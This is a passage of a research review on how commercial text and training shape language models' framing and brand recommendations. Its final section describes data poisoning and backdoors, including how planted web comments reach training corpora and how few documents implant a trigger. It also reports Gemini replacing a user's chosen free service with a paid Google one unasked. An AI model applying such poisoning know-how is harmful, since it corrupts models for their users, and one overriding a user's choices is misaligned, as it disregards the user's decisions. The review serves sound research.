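Waight and colleagues ran their experiment with a government's text, but nobody has run it with sellers' text, so the zeros are not evidence that commercial framing has no effect. The experiment would be no harder with sellers' text. A researcher could continue pretraining one copy of an open model on formula makers' advice pages and another on independent advice about the same topics, then ask both the same questions.

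### Promotional tone

A chatbot can sound promotional without favoring any seller. If it calls every mattress luxurious, no brand gains an advantage over another, although the whole industry might benefit. Researchers could also use Idahl and colleagues' scale for promotional language in web pages to grade chatbot answers, which would show how common this tone is.

The best-known measurements of tone come from summaries. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise Amazon reviews of electronics and transcripts of news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

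*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an article from the researchers' university, UC San Diego, gives the figure as 26.5% and applies it to reviews, but the published average also includes interviews. Across the six models, the label changed for 22.4% of reviews and 30.5% of interviews, which average 26.4%.

Most of the changes don't look like salesmanship either. The first version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covers four of the models and lists the changes by direction. Adding them up gives the share of summaries that came out more positive or more negative than the original:

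| Model | Reviews, more positive | Reviews, more negative | Interviews, more positive | Interviews, more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

Three of the four models made reviews slightly or much more negative on balance when summarizing them, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. If models had learned from shopping pages to praise products, the reviews should have become more positive. The upward shift appears in the interviews, where there is nothing to sell. A simpler explanation is that summaries tend towards neutral, which would tone down enthusiastic reviews and soften grim news.

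These totals could still hide a bias toward positive framing, because they depend on how many reviews were positive to begin with. If 75% of the reviews were positive and 15% negative, GPT-3.5-turbo's figures would mean that it toned down about one in ten positive reviews but about one in three negative ones. A buyer who relies on complaints would then lose more information than the totals suggest.

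The labels are also imperfect. Alessa and colleagues told the study's reviewers that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 reviews. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, up to about 15% of the pairs would contain a mistake, and most of those would look like a change in sentiment. The share is probably lower, since an ambiguous review tends to get an ambiguous summary. But three of the models changed the label on only 14.5% to 16% of reviews, so labelling errors could account for much of that.

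The study's most quoted result comes from an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. People who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The university's article describes summary readers as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms.

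The researchers chose only summaries in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the four models of the first version, that happened to about 4% of reviews. The experiment shows that such a mistake can strongly affect a buyer, but it doesn't measure the average effect of summaries. A 32-point effect in 4% of cases would average a little over one point across all reviews, before counting any errors in the other direction.

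One of the study's reviewers objected that it did not compare the models with human summarisers, who also choose what to stress. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could never summarise reviews on this scale, so the useful question is whether the models' errors are acceptable. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to use summaries, but a human comparison would matter a lot for tracing the cause of the drift towards neutral, because people may drift in the same way.

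### Marketing text or assistant training

When a chatbot sounds too positive, its developer may have trained it to. People who rate sample answers may prefer a friendly, encouraging tone, and a model that learns to be encouraging about a user's essay could easily be encouraging about a product such as a mattress. This would happen even if the pretraining corpus contained no marketing.

The best political experiments avoid this problem. Waight and colleagues gave every version of Llama 2 the same assistant training, so it can't explain the differences between them. Feng and colleagues used models that had no assistant training. The UC San Diego study can't isolate the effect of assistant training, because every model it tested had already been through it. The models' summaries also gave extra weight to the beginning of the original in about 10% of cases, so the summary of a review that opened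 with praise and ended with complaints could be too positive for a reason unrelated to either explanation.

Ceron and colleagues followed one model family, OLMo 3, through its stages of training. The models already had the same political leanings before assistant training, but more weakly. The sample dialogues contained proportionally less political text than the pretraining corpus, but that text was more lopsided, with 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In this case, pretraining seems to have set the direction and assistant training to have strengthened it. A promotional slant could develop the same way. If another language model writes the sample dialogues, they may carry a promotional style that it learned from the web, in which case the pretraining and assistant-training explanations would overlap.

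Assistant training can also hide a framing. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a model before and after assistant training by pushing its internal activity towards a political position, a technique called steering. Steering made the model write partisan text before assistant training, but afterwards it kept writing balanced text. An internal measure of partisanship still moved by the same amount in both versions. The result comes from a single model under artificial pressure, but it suggests that a balanced tone is weak evidence that a model has absorbed no slant.

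To separate the two causes for commercial text, researchers would need to pretrain two models, one with marketing and one with other text in its place, and test each before and after the same assistant training. If praise for mattresses appears only after assistant training, and equally in both models, it would come from the developer. If the praise is stronger in the model pretrained with marketing, the marketing is at least partly responsible. Models without assistant training follow instructions poorly, so researchers would have to give them the start of a product description to continue instead of a question to answer.

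## Brand preferences in product recommendations

Many more studies examine which brands language models recommend than how the models describe them, because brand names are easier to count than framings. Researchers can ask a chatbot to recommend a running shoe a thousand times, count how often it names each brand, and compare the counts with each brand's sales, advertising or search traffic. Very few of these studies test where the preferences come from.

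### Which brands models name

Brand popularity bias is a model's tendency to name widely known brands more often than others. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, measured it in Italy with 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They based the questions on real Google searches, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar each question ten times, with web search on and off, and with and without a short description of the buyer. The 19,200 answers included 1,176 brands that at least one system mentioned five times or more.

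Popularity was measured by the number of Google searches for a brand's name in Italy. With web search on, the systems mentioned the most popular fifth of brands, and cited their websites, 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the same sector.

The bias was about as strong when the models answered from memory as when they searched the web. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of 100 with web search off, and in 0.89 more with it on. Retrieval may fail to correct the bias partly because the model's memory influences what it searches for. When GPT-5.5 answered travel questions, its first search query, written before it had read any results, included 45% of the most popular brands it later mentioned, but only 7% of the least popular. The gap was smaller for insurance (8% and 1%).

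Some of the popularity effect may reflect how many products a brand sells. Monaco and colleagues counted each brand across all the questions in its sector, and a large insurer that covers cars, pets and bicycles is a sensible answer to more of them than a specialist in bicycle insurance. They suggest that future studies compare recommendations with an independent list of offers matched for price and specification. The bias was weaker when the question came with a description of the buyer, perhaps because the model could then consider a stated budget or level of experience as well as a brand's fame.

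In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew up lists of competing brands, mainly from market data, so that they could see which brands models leave out as well as which they mention. With web search off, they asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise, making 40 requests per model in each category.

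They used two measures. Brand Recommendation Probability, or BRP@*k*, is the share of lists in which a brand appears among the first *k* names. Mean reciprocal rank also takes the brand's position into account:

MRR = (1/*n*) Σ (1/rank)

Here *n* is the number of lists, and a list without the brand adds zero. If a brand is first in one list, second in two, and missing from a fourth, its BRP@5 is 75% and its MRR is (1 + ½ + ½ + 0)/4 = 0.5.

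Five drill makers, including DeWalt and Ryobi, appeared in every list of drills the models gave, while Craftsman and Black+Decker appeared in none. L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer were missing from every list of hiking jackets. Popularity, which Malthouse and colleagues measured with Kantar's salience score, explained little of this. Disney Cruise Line scored much higher than Viking (111 against 70), but the models recommended Viking prominently and Disney almost never.

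The researchers then compared the MRR of 82 brands with advertising spending, press mentions, online conversation, Google search interest and Wikipedia page views. All five tended to be higher for brands with a higher MRR. In a statistical model that combined them, search interest was the strongest predictor, followed by online conversation, and the other three added little. Because the five measures are correlated, their ranking is more informative than the exact coefficients.

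Malthouse and colleagues conclude that evidence of popularity bias is limited. This seems to contradict Monaco and colleagues, but the two studies define popularity differently. Monaco and colleagues measure it by Google searches, which were the best predictor of prominence in the study by Malthouse and colleagues. Both sets of results fit the idea that models favour brands that people look up and talk about, which are not always the brands with the highest salience scores.

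Recommendations can also be concentrated and stable. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) asked three systems 250 questions about 50 brands in five industries, in February and again in September. In February, for 204 of the questions, at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers. The brands' shares of recommendations hardly changed between the two dates (rank correlation 0.994). However, 55 of the questions named one of the brands, which makes that brand more likely to appear in the answer. Żatuchin is also affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI.

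Models' brand preferences also depend on a brand's country. Monaco and colleagues cite *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2024) as finding that models favour global brands over local ones. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American entities across ten commercial and cultural topics. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was more balanced but still had detectable geographic preferences.

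### Naming a brand and recommending it

Models often recommend a different brand from the one they name first. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 categories in four ways. The models typically answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one.

| Request | Answers matching the brand the model usually names | Categories where the most common answer changed |
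|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 of 42 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 of 42 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 of 42 |
| Recommend brands, then pick one | 31% | 26 of 42 |

The models generally made the same switches, from Chrome to Firefox, from WhatsApp to Signal and from Walmart to Aldi. The brand a model usually named, the market leader, still appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations, but the model picked it only 31% of the time.

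This limits what popularity can explain, but it is compatible with the Italian results, because a model may favour well-known brands over obscure ones without favouring the best-known brand. Brooks is a specialist brand compared with Nike, but it is probably much better known than most of the 1,176 brands that Monaco and colleagues studied.

A chatbot may also answer from memory when it could search the web. In a small check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search and asked it for a recommendation and a final pick in all 42 categories. It never searched. GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of the Italian calls with web search on, and Gemini in 44%, so search rates vary a lot between systems and set-ups.

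### Real names against invented ones

Popular brands may sell better products, so a controlled experiment has to keep the product the same and change only the name. Brand familiarity bias is the advantage that a name familiar to the model has over an unfamiliar one when the product description is the same.

In their second study, Monaco and colleagues gave four models 24 of their questions, each with five product pages to rank, and turned web search off. They kept four of the pages fixed and replaced the brand and product names on the fifth, leaving the rest of its text unchanged. They also made three rewrites of the fifth page that changed its style but not its facts, and varied the order of the pages. The main experiment produced 38,400 rankings.

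The table shows the average rank of the changed page. The first and last figures are published averages, and the middle three are calculated from the published differences.

| Names on the page | Average rank (1 is best, 5 is worst) |
|---|---|
| Real brand, real product | 3.21 |
| Real brand, invented product | 3.35 |
| Better-known rival, invented product | 3.41 |
| Lesser-known rival, invented product | 3.46 |
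| Invented brand, invented product | 3.65 |

An invented brand lowered the page by 0.44 positions (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.69), about the same as dropping one place in 44 of 100 rankings. About a third of this drop came from the invented product name and the rest from the brand. Even a lesser-known real brand ranked 0.19 positions higher than an invented one, but the difference between better-known and lesser-known rivals was not statistically significant. Whether the model recognized the name at all mattered much more than how popular the name was.

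A model might also recognise a page from its wording. With all the names removed, the models guessed the original brand correctly 38% of the time. The questions where they guessed well were not the ones where the real name helped most, so recognising the text doesn't seem to explain the result.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested a more extreme case. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products with the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. One had a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented brands, such as PureGlow Essence. Their Incumbent Advantage Index is

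IAI = (share of trials in which the model recommends the real brand) / (1/10)

An index of 1 means the real brand gets no more than its even share, and 10 is the maximum. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, so the index was 10. This included trials in Chinese, although one of the real brands, EltaMD, appeared in at most 20% of the models' own top-five sunscreen lists in that language. A model can therefore choose a brand over unknown names even if it would rarely suggest that brand unprompted.

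The index measures how consistently the real brand wins, not how strong the preference is. If two products are otherwise tied, even a slight preference can decide every trial. To measure the strength of the preference, Chu and Hou gave the invented brand progressively better specifications. The table shows how often the invented brand won, starting with the smallest improvement they tested in each case. The last five rows come from a separate experiment that kept the specifications the same and changed only the invented brand's description.

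| Change to the invented brand's listing | Share of trials it won |
|---|---|
| No change | 4–6% |
| Slightly higher rating | 64.3% |
| Slightly lower price | 66.8% |
| More reviews | 79.7% |
| Claims of authority, such as a clinical trial | 73.3% |
| Customer testimonials and other social proof | 50.7% |
| Anchoring | 12.9% |
| Scarcity | 11.6% |
| Loss aversion | 9.6% |

Chu and Hou estimate that the invented brand would win half the time with a rating advantage of 0.075 stars, a discount of 7.3%, or 1.6 times as many reviews. These estimates are approximate because they interpolated between no advantage and the smallest one they tested. The estimates also average over models that behaved very differently. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude.

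In a further experiment, the products' ratings, prices and reviews accounted for 82.4% of the variation in rank, and the brand for 1.2%. The researchers chose products whose specifications ranged from poor to excellent, which increased the share of variation that specifications explained. Brand had the most influence when specifications were middling, with real brands averaging a rank of 1.50 out of ten, compared with 5.62 for invented ones. Many real shopping decisions involve several middling products with similar ratings, so the 1.2% figure doesn't show that brands hardly matter in real shopping.

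The main experiments used only skincare, where buyers find quality hard to judge in advance. But Anker and Duracell also won every trial against invented brands of USB cables and batteries with identical specifications. As with skincare, small advantages for the invented brands were enough to overcome that lead.

### Which sales cues work

Tests of persuasive product descriptions show which kinds of sales language sway a model. *Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of cues on invented coffee machines, cameras and books, so no real brand had an advantage. The researchers changed one product's description at a time and asked six models, one of them in two versions, for recommendations.

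Stating that thousands of people had recently bought a product, a form of social proof, generally made models recommend it more often. For coffee machines and cameras, where the change was statistically significant, it raised the recommendation rate by about 10 to 22 percentage points. Presenting the price as a discount also raised the rate. Exclusivity cues lowered it by 16 to 46 points, and scarcity cues lowered it by about 14 to 23. These averages leave out products with no significant change, so they overstate the typical effect. One sentence in the paper lists scarcity and exclusivity among the cues that increase recommendations, but the paper's abstract and detailed results show the opposite.

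Appeals to authority had mixed effects in this study but were the most effective cue in Chu and Hou's. The wording may explain the difference. Chu and Hou used fabricated clinical evidence, in some cases with a sample size and a *p*-value, which looks like information about the product. They calculate that such claims had the same effect as up to 0.17 extra rating points. The most aggressive version reduced the invented brand's win rate from 55.0% to 8.8% with Claude, while the rate with GPT-4o-mini rose to 92.5%.

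Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting a page's style without changing its facts improved its rank by an average of only 0.02 positions, which was not statistically significant. The rewrites used techniques from generative engine optimization, the practice of altering pages so that AI systems recommend them. They put the key facts first, made the text more fluent or gave it a more authoritative tone. The contrast with the clinical claims suggests that models respond much more to new claims, including false ones, than to changes in style.

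Sales phrases that signal scarcity or exclusivity, such as "only three left", are common on the commercial web. That these cues did not help suggests that training on such text did not teach models to choose whatever sounds most like an advertisement. Models may have learned that pages with this language are less reliable, or assistant training may have taught them to ignore pressure. In either case, commercial text could still influence which brands a model knows.

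### Cloud and software providers

Programmers increasingly let models choose services, often without asking for a recommendation. A programmer who asks for code that transcribes speech may receive code that calls Google's paid service. Cloud providers' documentation and tutorials are commercial text, but a quality filter is likely to keep them because they are also useful technical writing.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, analysed 591,083 answers from seven models on 30 kinds of programming task. They used the Gini index to measure how unevenly each model used the available providers. The index is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one. When the models wrote new code, the median index was 0.80. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech-recognition code, even though Google didn't make the model.

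Zhang and colleagues say that models rarely used some alternatives despite their popularity and market share. But the researchers prompted for "open-source services", which may have favoured providers with free libraries and plenty of example code. They also found that models sometimes replaced a service the user had already chosen. In one real case, a researcher asked Gemini to debug code that used Dragonfly, which is free, and Gemini rewrote the code to use a paid Google service.

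That raises the question of whether models favour their own maker's products. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested ten models from companies that sell the relevant services or have close ties to a seller. They compared each model with three others from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known ties to the sellers in the test:

bias = (model's use of the affiliated provider) − (average use of that provider by the three other models)

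If Gemini chose Google in 60% of cases and the other models chose it in 40%, Gemini's bias would be 20 percentage points. The comparison accounts for Google's general popularity, since that should also affect the other models.

Six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias towards the affiliated provider when they wrote code directly. The largest bias was 18.8 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its bias grew to 39.2 points when it worked as an agent and built a collection of ten files. If it chose Google for the first file, it tended to choose Google for later files with unrelated tasks, with a persistence score of 90.3%.

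Catal and colleagues make no claim about why this happens. A company might train its model on more of its own documentation, reward code that uses its own services, or give the model examples that happen to use them. The excess is unlikely to come from web text that all developers use in similar proportions. Models do not always favour their maker's products. Parikh found that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their recommendations of an AI assistant, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

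### Whether the preference is a fault

Monaco and colleagues propose that, to be fair, a ranking should place two pages with equal content equally. By that standard, any advantage from a familiar brand name is unfair. But they acknowledge that established brands often have more consumer trust, quality control and satisfied users, so most shoppers may want them recommended.

A brand name carries information that a product page leaves out. A shopper who chooses CeraVe over an unknown cream with the same ingredients may be relying on years of other people's experience, and a known company may be easier to reach if something goes wrong. The same kind of reasoning supports a model's preference for known brands. In the experiment by Chu and Hou, every invented brand had 5,000 reviews. A product with that many real reviews would usually have left some trace on the web, so the absence of its name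 from a model's training data is grounds for suspicion.

These reasons are weaker for a brand that launched after the model's training data ends. It may be excellent and have thousands of genuine reviews, but the model can't distinguish it from an invented brand. Monaco and colleagues recommend testing such brands with web search on. This would show whether reading about a new company is enough to remove the disadvantage, which a test with made-up names can't show.

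A preference can also be reasonable in each conversation but harmful overall. Suppose a model is comparing two creams with identical specifications and correctly estimates that the better-known one has a 55% chance of being the better buy. The better-known cream is then the best recommendation for any individual shopper. But if the model recommends it to everyone, the lesser-known cream gets no recommendations, despite having a 45% chance of being better. It then earns fewer reviews and mentions, so later models have less training data about it. Some shoppers choosing for themselves would try the lesser-known cream out of curiosity or because a friend liked it.

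A brand preference is easier to call a fault when it makes the model overlook what the user asked for. Malthouse and colleagues wrote 20 requests for hiking jackets from imagined buyers, including a teacher who wanted something tough, affordable and practical rather than trendy. L.L.Bean describes its jackets in much the same way, but it appeared in only 5.4% of the lists. It may not have been the best choice, since that description comes from its own marketing and other brands also sell practical jackets. In the Dragonfly case, by contrast, the user had already chosen a free service, and Gemini replaced it without being asked.

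### Where the preference comes from

Brands that sell well are covered in news stories, forum threads, repair guides and customer complaints, as well as in affiliate reviews and their own marketing. A correlation between a brand's popularity and how often a model recommends it can't show which kinds of text the model learned the preference from. The correlation might also reflect quality, if better products attract both more buyers and more praise.

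Żatuchin describes, but does not measure, three factors that could determine which brands a model includes: frequent mentions in the training corpus, web search results, and training for even-handed answers, which encourages the model to list several options.

The closest work to a count of brands in an open corpus is *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, by Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026). They indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo 3 models and counted how often each of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared. They then asked two of the models which name in each pair was more popular, and converted the answers into a ranking.

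For the 400 products, the larger model's ranking correlated with the corpus counts at 0.72, the smaller model's at 0.65, and Wikipedia page views at 0.69. These figures are so high partly because the researchers chose the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent products from a sample of 5,000 and left out the middle. Among the rare products alone, the models' correlations were 0.48 and 0.54, still well above the 0.27 for page views.

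Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the corpus shapes the models' judgments more than real-world popularity does. Their results are consistent with this, but the published correlations are only between each measure and the corpus counts. Separating the two explanations would also require comparing the models' judgments directly with page views. In addition, a mention in a lawsuit counts the same as one in an affiliate review.

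Judging which product is more popular is different from recommending one, as Parikh's results for the same two OLMo models show. Parikh tested them and a third open model, Tulu 3, at each stage of training. After pretraining, Tulu already associated different brands with recommendations and with fame. It completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10.

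Product recommendations are typical of affiliate reviews, but they are also common in forum posts and personal blogs. Firefox, Signal and DuckDuckGo are free to use, so publishers probably earn little commission from recommending them. For these brands at least, enthusiasts seem a more likely source of recommendations than affiliate marketing.

The biggest change came later, in a stage called direct preference optimization. The developer shows the model pairs of answers, one marked as better, and trains it to favour that one. When Parikh offered the models a choice between the brand that most models recommend and the one that most models name, this stage raised the probability of the recommended brand by 11 to 24 points. However, when the smaller OLMo model wrote out its picks from its own lists, they changed mainly in the next stage.

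The training pairs contained almost no brand recommendations. In 260,000 pairs for OLMo 3, Parikh found only three in which the better answer recommended one of the brands that models tend to pick. The models' preferences also changed where no brand was involved, such as towards pesto over ketchup when asked to choose a sauce. Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the other language models that judged or wrote the better answers. Tulu moved 8 points towards the brands recommended by GPT-4o, which had rated Tulu's training answers. But if GPT-4o's preferences came partly from commercial text, that text could still have influenced Tulu indirectly.

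Malthouse and colleagues found some evidence that models link brands' own marketing messages to the right companies. Craftsman and L.L.Bean never appeared when the request named only the product category. When the researchers used wording from each brand's marketing materials in the request, without naming the brand, Craftsman appeared in 81.3% of lists and L.L.Bean in 88.5%. The models could have learned the link from the companies' websites, or from reviewers and journalists who repeated or independently described the same qualities.

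Advertising budgets added little to predictions of which brands models recommend. This is weak evidence against a commercial cause, because ad spending doesn't measure affiliate commissions or how many promotional articles mention a brand. Advertising might also work indirectly, by getting more people to search for a brand and talk about it online.

One experiment did change the training text. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied how models choose between online services that do the same job, such as identifying the language of a text. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens saturated with the name, description and other details of one company's service. The model chose that service from a group of five 0.6% of the time before this training and 12.8% of the time afterwards. Most of the increase came in the first third of the training.

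This shows that text about one seller can make a model choose that seller more often. An even split between the five services would have given that seller 20%, however, so the training removed much of its disadvantage but did not make the model favour it. The training text was also far more concentrated than anything in an ordinary corpus. In the same study, the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description matched the request, and promotional wording had no consistent effect.

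No published study appears to compare product recommendations with how often each brand occurs in an open corpus, let alone count commercial and other text separately. Most of the materials for such a study exist. Mozafari and colleagues have indexed the OLMo corpus, and Parikh has tested OLMo models at each stage of training. A researcher could use the page-format labels from Wettig and colleagues to count how often each mattress brand appears on product pages, in listicles, in news articles and in forums, then test which counts best predict the recommendations of the pretrained model and the finished chatbot.

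The number of reviews a brand has would be hard to separate from the number of forum threads about it, because brands with many reviews tend to have many threads too. Format labels also don't distinguish affiliate reviews from other reviews. It might be better to compare brands that people search for equally often, only some of which pay commissions. If models favoured the brands that pay commissions, affiliate text would be a more plausible cause, although those companies might also spend more on other marketing. Ruling that out would require retraining the models without the affiliate reviews.

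## Text planted to enter training data

Blankenstein and colleagues made a model choose one company's service more often by training it on text about that company. Only the developer of a commercial chatbot controls its training, but anyone can publish text on the web in the hope that the developer will train on it. Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change what the trained model does. Most research on it concerns attackers who want to sabotage or misuse a model, but a seller who wants a model to prefer its brand would face the same obstacles.

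### Getting into the corpus

For planted text to change what a model asserts, a crawler has to save the page, and the text has to pass the developer's filters and deduplication. The model then has to learn from the text and retain what it learned through assistant training. The seller doesn't directly control any of these steps.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten popular datasets and concluded that outsiders could plant content in them. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change before a developer downloads it. Wikipedia's periodic snapshots can also preserve a malicious edit that moderators later reverse. The researchers conservatively estimated that outsiders could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They studied access to datasets, not what a model learns from planted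 content, and at the time knew of no real attack of this kind.

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at ordinary web pages, where outsiders can often post comments. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages instead of posting any. In a recent Common Crawl snapshot, 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed the filters:

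0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

A comment aimed at a random page would therefore reach the corpus about once in 750 attempts. The true rate may be lower, since fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. Surface rules, language filters and a quality classifier each removed more than half of the pages that reached them, while deduplication made no difference. The planted comments were rarely the reason a page was removed, as pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often (7.2%). Repeatedly rewording the planted text did not significantly improve its chances.

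A mattress company has an easier start because it owns a website and can pay for articles on other sites. Its pages still have to pass the filters, which remove product pages much more often than listicles. Ordinary display advertising won't help it. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on crawled pages and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser displays the page. Their check excluded sponsored articles and affiliate links, which are part of the page.

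Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a test of this step, claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, compared with about 1% for strings of gibberish, the kind of odd-looking text that many other attacks rely on.

### Planted brand preferences

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the experiment closest to advertising. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted. From each of 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, they picked one at random and wrote dialogues in which an assistant always preferred it. They then gave the models assistant training on clean data and asked new questions about the same pairs. The models still leaned consistently towards the chosen products.

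The planted text came to about 100 million tokens, probably one to two million for each pair. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. That worked with 0.001% of the training text, but we can't infer from this how little text would shift a brand preference.

Graf and colleagues did test smaller amounts of planted text for brands. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, planting a preference for Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The table shows how often the largest model preferred the planted brand, averaged over the three pairs. A model with no preference would score 50%.

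| Planted share of training text | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the smallest amount, about half a million tokens, moved the pretrained model by 11 points. Assistant training then removed most of the effect. The remaining two or three points could be chance, since they come from three pairs of brands with 20 test items each. Smaller models kept more of the preference, with about 40% of the shift remaining at 65 million weights and less than 15% at 709 million and above.

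These texts had user and assistant labels, which a developer could easily filter out. A version without the labels looked more like ordinary web text. At the highest dose, this version moved the largest model by 18.2 points before assistant training but had no measurable effect afterwards (−0.3 points).

It isn't clear why the preferences lasted better in the earlier experiment. Zhang and colleagues used larger models, different chat formats and different assistant training. For each pair, both experiments repeated the same 40 or so short texts many times. Given what Allen-Zhu and Li found about fixed wording, more varied text might have a longer-lasting effect.

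Promotion planted in the sample dialogues used to train an assistant would avoid the loss of effect between pretraining and the finished chatbot. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes planting promotion for a fictitious company, Gibble, in a model's sample dialogues. A second model trained on the first one's answers also promoted the company. But developers usually assemble these dialogues privately, so a seller can't add promotion to them just by publishing a web page.

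### The 250-document result

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tried to create a backdoor in language models, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the input (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data in which a trigger phrase came before random gibberish.

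The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. It failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives assistant training. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker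 would have to try commenting on almost 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents included.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes another backdoor that survived all later training. The team tied a harmful action to a trigger using ordinary prose that made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. The behaviour persisted more strongly in larger models, in tests of models with up to 4 billion weights. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted showed the opposite trend.

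### Why a claim about a known product is different

Souly and colleagues chose a trigger that had no established meaning. No other text in the corpus contradicted what should follow it, so extra clean text barely diluted the effect. A claim about a known product competes with everything else in the corpus on the same question, so their result does not show that 250 articles are enough to make a chatbot recommend a company's mattress.

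A model that minimises its loss tends to reproduce the proportions in its training text. Suppose *t* existing passages judge a product, *a* of them call it excellent, and the seller plants *n* more that all call it excellent. The share of favourable passages becomes

(*a* + *n*) / (*t* + *n*)

For an unused trigger phrase, *a* and *t* are both zero, so the share is 100% however large the rest of the corpus is. The model still needs enough examples to learn the association, which is presumably why 100 documents failed. The table compares the trigger with two invented mattresses, on the assumption that the model has learned both names and gives each passage equal weight.

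| | Unused trigger | Obscure mattress | Famous mattress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing passages | 0 | 20 | 50,000 |
| Favourable passages | 0 | 5 | 12,500 |
| Favourable share before planting | None exist | 25% | 25% |
| Favourable share after planting 250 | 100% | 94% | 25.4% |

The same 250 passages greatly change the obscure mattress's reputation but barely affect the famous one's. The famous brand's maker would have to plant 625,000 passages to reach 94%.

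The shares in the table apply only when a user asks about the obscure maker's mattress by name, so the campaign helps the maker less than the table suggests. If a user asks which mattress is best, text about every other brand also affects the answer. Suppose 50,000 passages already name a best mattress and none of them names the obscure one. After the campaign adds 250 that do, the obscure mattress is named best in 250 of 50,250 passages, or 0.5%. A chatbot that picks the most likely answer would still never recommend it.

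Real training does not follow this arithmetic exactly. Although Boeing and Airbus are both famous, half a million planted tokens per pair shifted the pretrained model's preferences by 11 points on average. This is possibly because few web pages directly compare the two companies on narrow topics such as after-sales support, so the planted text had little competition on the test questions.

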